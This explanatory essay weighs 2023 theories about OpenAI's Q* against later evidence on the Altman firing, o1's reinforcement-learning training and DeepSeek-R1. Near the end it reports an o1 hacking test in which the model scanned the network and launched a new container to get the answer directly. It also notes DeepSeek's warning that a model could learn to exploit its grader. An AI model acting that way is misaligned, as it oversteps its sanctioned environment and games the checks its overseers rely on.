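Many people on X read the name as Q-learning plus A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each partial route, A* adds the distance so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. In a reasoning system, a learned Q function might supply the estimates, but nobody could guarantee they would never be too high.

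Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, started from this guess, which he called a "tin hat theory". In *The Q* hypothesis* (2023), he noted that it left out what the system would search through, and suggested a tree of reasoning steps. The Tree of Thoughts method, published that May, has a language model propose several next steps, score them, continue from the promising ones and abandon the rest.

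A calculation shows why this might help. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. Only about one attempt in 35 will be fully correct, so the model writes about 350 steps for each correct solution. A system that checks each step as it goes and retries only the failures needs about 14. That figure assumes a perfect checker and no dead ends like the one in the seating puzzle.

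Lambert proposed that OpenAI scored such trees with process reward models and then trained the generator on the results by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of outputs. He took the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters report to mean that AI was labeling the steps instead of people. AI labeling would remove the most expensive part of the published method, and it explains the need for so much computing at least as well as Philip's million-dollar answers do. Lambert thought the whole thing was a "much smaller" leap than people believed. He also dismissed the generic reading of Q* as too silly for a real leak, although Philip's researcher had taken it seriously.

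Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, based his explanation of Q* on AlphaGo, which used one network to suggest promising moves and another to judge the positions they led to. Lee compared these to OpenAI's generator and verifier, and guessed that Q* combined them with tree search and, ideally, reinforcement learning. He noted that DeepMind's AlphaGo paper also used the letter Q for its estimates of moves. He saw two obstacles. OpenAI would need an automatic way to check solutions, and a general reasoner would have to learn from its failed attempts while working on a problem, whereas AlphaGo's networks did not change during a game.

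Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning, and that the company had hired Noam Brown to work on planning. In a post preserved in a mailing-list message by JFS, he wrote that nearly every top laboratory was trying to replace token-by-token prediction with planning. Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2023), also thought models lacked planning, because they failed at unfamiliar puzzles that required backtracking. LeCun means something more specific by planning, however, which would not include a search through written reasoning. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he describes planning with a "world model" that predicts what an action will do and is learned from images, video and other data as well as text.

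The Decoder pointed to OpenAI's work on process supervision, as Philip did. It described the method as reinforcement learning with human feedback, although in the published experiments the feedback trained only the verifier.

Gary Marcus read the name as a reference to A*, but he was more interested in whether the method would work outside the laboratory. In 2019 OpenAI had shown a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube, using a cube fitted with sensors, and it later closed its robotics division. Lee cited the robot as a sign of OpenAI's experience with reinforcement learning, while Marcus saw it as a reason to doubt that success at grade-school math would lead to changing the world. He conceded that past hype proved nothing about Q* and that he did not know enough to judge it.

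### What would tell the readings apart

Most of these theories would predict a good score on grade-school math, so such a score could not distinguish between them. They differ more in how the system would produce an answer and whether the generator itself would change.

| Reading | While answering | Training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Philip's main theory | Write many full solutions and pick the best by its steps | Not required |
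| Liu's STaR suggestion | Nothing unusual | Repeated training on its own successes |
| Lambert | Search a tree of steps | Offline reinforcement learning from step scores |
| Lee | Search as AlphaGo does | Ideally reinforcement learning |
| Q-learning plus A* | Search guided by learned estimates | Unspecified |
| LeCun | Plan instead of only predicting tokens | Unspecified |

One test would be to let the system write a single solution, with no search and no verifier. Most of the gain would disappear if Philip's main theory were right, because the generator would be no better than before, but it would remain if Liu were right. The tree-search theories predict an especially large gain on problems like the seating puzzle, where an early choice can rule out every solution without any immediate sign that it has.

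They also disagreed about who would check the steps. Lambert expected AI to do it, and Lee thought the checking had to be automatic, but Philip's account could work with more human labels.

Despite the excitement around Q*, Philip, like Marcus, doubted that success in math would carry over easily to the rest of the world. Lee was also skeptical that Q* was the crucial breakthrough, but he thought step-by-step methods developed for math could have much broader uses.

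## What became known between 2024 and 2026

### Why the board fired Altman

Later evidence makes it less likely that the letter led to Altman's firing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the firing followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or "the pace of development". A board alarmed by Q* would have had those concerns. The directors who released the summary also declared their full confidence in Altman, so on its own it would be fairly weak evidence.

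But Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, agreed on this point. She told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. In May 2024 she gave an example, reported by Fortune (2024). In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that made Anthropic, a rival company, look better on safety than OpenAI. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

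Several of these people later testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" for the firing and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he also said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. That dates them to around the end of 2022, so they can't have begun with a discovery made in 2023.

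Sutskever had described the 52-page memo in an October 2025 deposition. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Two parts relate loosely to the Q* story. One concerned what Altman had told Murati about an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model. The other involved Jakub Pachocki, whom The Information had credited with helping to build Q*, but the complaint was that Altman had told him and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would be run.

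None of these accounts mentions a letter about Q*. The Information reported that the judge had barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, so the letter's absence from the trial is only weak evidence that no letter existed. Researchers may still have written to the board, but neither Toner nor Sutskever gave such a letter as a reason for the firing, and Philip was right to caution that a lot else had been going on.

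### From Q* to o1

Altman came close to confirming that Q* was real. When The Verge asked him about it shortly after his return in November 2023, he said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". Calling it a leak implies that some of what the press reported was true, though not necessarily every detail.

Reuters reported in July 2024 that Strawberry had previously been called Q*, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September. When Brown, Lightman and their colleague Ilge Akkaya appeared on Sequoia Capital's podcast, the host introduced them as researchers on "Project Strawberry, or o1". Reports in January 2026 said that Jerry Tworek had worked on Q* before it became o1. OpenAI credits Tworek as the overall leader of the research in its list of contributors to o1.

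This is good evidence that the three names belong to one line of work, but it doesn't show that whatever people saw in 2023 already used o1's method. Kaiser said in his October 2025 talk that the team had worked on o1 for a few years before releasing it. At OpenAI's forum talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* in October 2024, someone asked three of the developers about their first "aha moment". One replied that progress had been very smooth, with no single day on which the model suddenly worked. That doesn't fit well with the word "breakthrough", though a colleague seeing a demonstration for the first time might well have chosen it.

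### How o1 learns and answers

One of the three speakers, Giambattista Parascandolo, had joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. He showed the forum an old test that asks for the total weight of potatoes a shop sells if it sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, for a correct total of 322.

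Such prompts helped, but the model's reasoning was short and unreliable. Training the model on better examples was difficult because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so the developers used reinforcement learning to let it develop its own way of reasoning.

In the basic procedure Kaiser described, a model already trained on a large amount of text writes a chain of thought and then an answer. The trainers have either the correct answer or a program that can check the model's answer, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is needed because the model writes a chain by choosing one word after another, and ordinary training methods can't adjust the model directly through those choices.

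In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, OpenAI wrote that the model learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one isn't working. In one example, o1 had to work out why "oyfjdnisdr" stands for "think". It tried anagrams and simple substitutions, and eventually found that each pair of letters in the code gives one letter of the message. O is the 15th letter of the alphabet and Y is the 25th, so their average is 20, which gives T. The whole process, including the false starts, took place in one long chain of thought.

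OpenAI found that accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and also with more time spent thinking. Both graphs use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation, not just adding a fixed amount. The post gives these averages for the 2024 exams, which have 15 problems each:

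| Method | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 1.8 | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 11.1 | 74% |
| o1, majority vote among 64 answers | 12.5 | 83% |
| o1, 1,000 answers re-ranked by a learned scorer | 13.9 | 93% |

The last row closely resembles what Philip proposed, though OpenAI did not say whether the scorer graded individual steps.

But most of the improvement came before any re-ranking. A single o1 answer scored 62 percentage points higher than a single GPT-4o answer, and re-ranking 1,000 samples with the scorer added another 19. The generator had become much better, which favors Peter Liu's STaR suggestion over Philip's main theory. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a single o1 answer includes a long chain of thought and so already uses a lot of test-time compute.

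On the 500 MATH problems where the process reward model had reached 78.2% in 2023, o1 scored 94.8% with one attempt per problem. Philip was right that the score would move toward 100%, but OpenAI did not need his method of selecting among solutions to raise it.

OpenAI still used selection when it wanted the best result. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, it trained a version of o1 further on programming and had it write many candidate programs. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system chose them using test cases and a learned scorer, and it earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random choices. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362 points without any selection strategy, above the gold-medal threshold. The contest's grading then identified the working programs, so the extra attempts didn't depend on an imperfect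 verifier.

### The video's claims against the record

OpenAI lists Lightman, Cobbe, Kosaraju, Brown and Sutskever among o1's 21 "foundational contributors", and Kaiser among its seven research leaders. Pachocki and Szymon Sidor are also leaders, so they did work on the same project as the verifier researchers. Philip had focused on the right people, although he missed Tworek. The overlap in staff doesn't prove that o1 and the verifier papers share a method.

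Philip was also right about test-time compute, but he expected it to go into a huge number of samples, whereas o1 normally uses it on one long attempt. In clips included in the Q* video, Kaiser suggested training the chains of thought, which was closer to o1's design than Philip's own hypothesis.

The video was most accurate about reinforcement learning of the generator. Philip had wondered whether OpenAI had taken that step after *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and it had, although the idea was not part of his main hypothesis.

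He was less tentative days after the o1 preview came out. In *o1 - What is Going On?* (2024), he admitted to being "ridiculously biased" but called the earlier video "absolutely bang on" in its predictions about Q*. He replayed its passage on reinforcement learning, presenting it as a prediction, and its hypothesis about sampling a trillion solutions, without mentioning how differently o1 worked. The earlier video was right about the general direction, but his praise is too generous about the mechanism it proposed.

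It is still unclear whether OpenAI graded the steps. In the follow-up video, Philip suggested that OpenAI had generated varied chains of thought and then trained the model on those with a correct answer and correct reasoning throughout. His main evidence was a talk in which Brown showed the graph from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and said the line looked as if it would keep rising with more samples. Philip called this "as big a hint as you're going to get" that the paper was key to o1. The talk shows that Brown thought the result was important, but not that OpenAI used it to train o1. A year later Kaiser described the reward only in terms of correct answers. That counts against Philip's theory, although Kaiser was giving a simplified account of current practice and didn't rule out step-level rewards in 2023.

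In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed that such rewards weren't necessary. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for a correct final answer and for following a set format. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution was scored by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all four solutions in a group follow the format, so only their answers matter, and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

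R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and tree search, without success. It found steps hard to define and judge, and warned that the model generating them could learn to exploit the model grading them. Tree search had too many possible continuations to explore. These results are evidence of what is enough to train a reasoning model, but OpenAI may have used a different method. DeepSeek also had the advantage of starting after o1 had shown that the general approach could work.

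The public descriptions of o1 don't support the rival theories that relied on tree search either. The forum speakers said the model explores options "within the context itself", meaning in the text it is writing. It can abandon one approach and try another, which gives it some of the benefits of a search without a separate program to manage the branches.

Philip offered STaR as a guess about the star in Q*, but it has proved more relevant than that suggests. Reuters' comparison of Strawberry to STaR was reasonable, since o1 also learns from its own successful reasoning, but the methods differ. For instance, STaR discards failed attempts, while reinforcement learning can also make them less likely, as in DeepSeek's case. The resemblance doesn't show that the star in Q* came from STaR, and no one at OpenAI has explained the name in any of these talks or posts.

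Philip had favored using existing data efficiently over synthetic data as a response to the shortage of training data. Kaiser's talk supports the point about efficiency. The model implied by the GSM8K scaling curve would have needed more text than the internet contains. Kaiser said that models trained on almost the whole internet scored about 13% on AIME, and that reinforcement learning on a comparatively small number of math and coding problems raised their scores to 80% or 90%. But o1 also learned from chains of thought it had written itself, which are ordinarily considered synthetic data. The method needs fewer problems and human examples, but the model generates a great deal of text to learn from.

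Nothing in the later record supports the idea that a million-dollar run frightened the researchers. Sutskever's warning about the creativity of reinforcement learning, which Philip had played as background, turned out to be more relevant. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, o1 was supposed to break into a program running in a container, an isolated software environment, but the container had failed to start. The model scanned the network, tried to repair the fault, and then started a new container in a way that gave it the answer directly. No one had planned that solution, but it was a small incident in a test environment and far from a threat to humanity.

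### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2023, Brown asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a very valuable answer. Speakers at the October 2024 forum still used the hypothesis as an example of an extremely hard question. One of them said that a model "should take a year or more" to solve it, and Parascandolo said their models could think for perhaps a couple of hours at most. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026.

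Brown's example was therefore a good one, and his question is no longer hypothetical for mathematics. The proof alone doesn't show whether he was right to emphasize longer computation so much, because the training of models had also improved over those three years.

It does make Philip's prediction of "a big step forward for narrow domains like mathematics" look modest. His 2023 hypothesis was about scores on a set of competition problems. In 2024 he compared o1 to a librarian who can't retrieve a book that isn't in the library, and there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to retrieve. But he allowed that o1 might combine familiar steps in ways people hadn't tried, which better describes how a new proof can come about.

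His other judgment, that the development was "in no way yet a solution for AGI", is harder to test with a proof, because proofs have checkable answers. In October 2025 Kaiser still considered the need for such answers the main obstacle. He said, for example, that models couldn't yet go to a bar and tell a joke that suited the people there. But the method had already spread well beyond mathematics. Kaiser described reasoning models that had learned to search the web for a zoo's opening hours instead of memorizing them, and o1 had outscored experts with PhDs on a test of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics.
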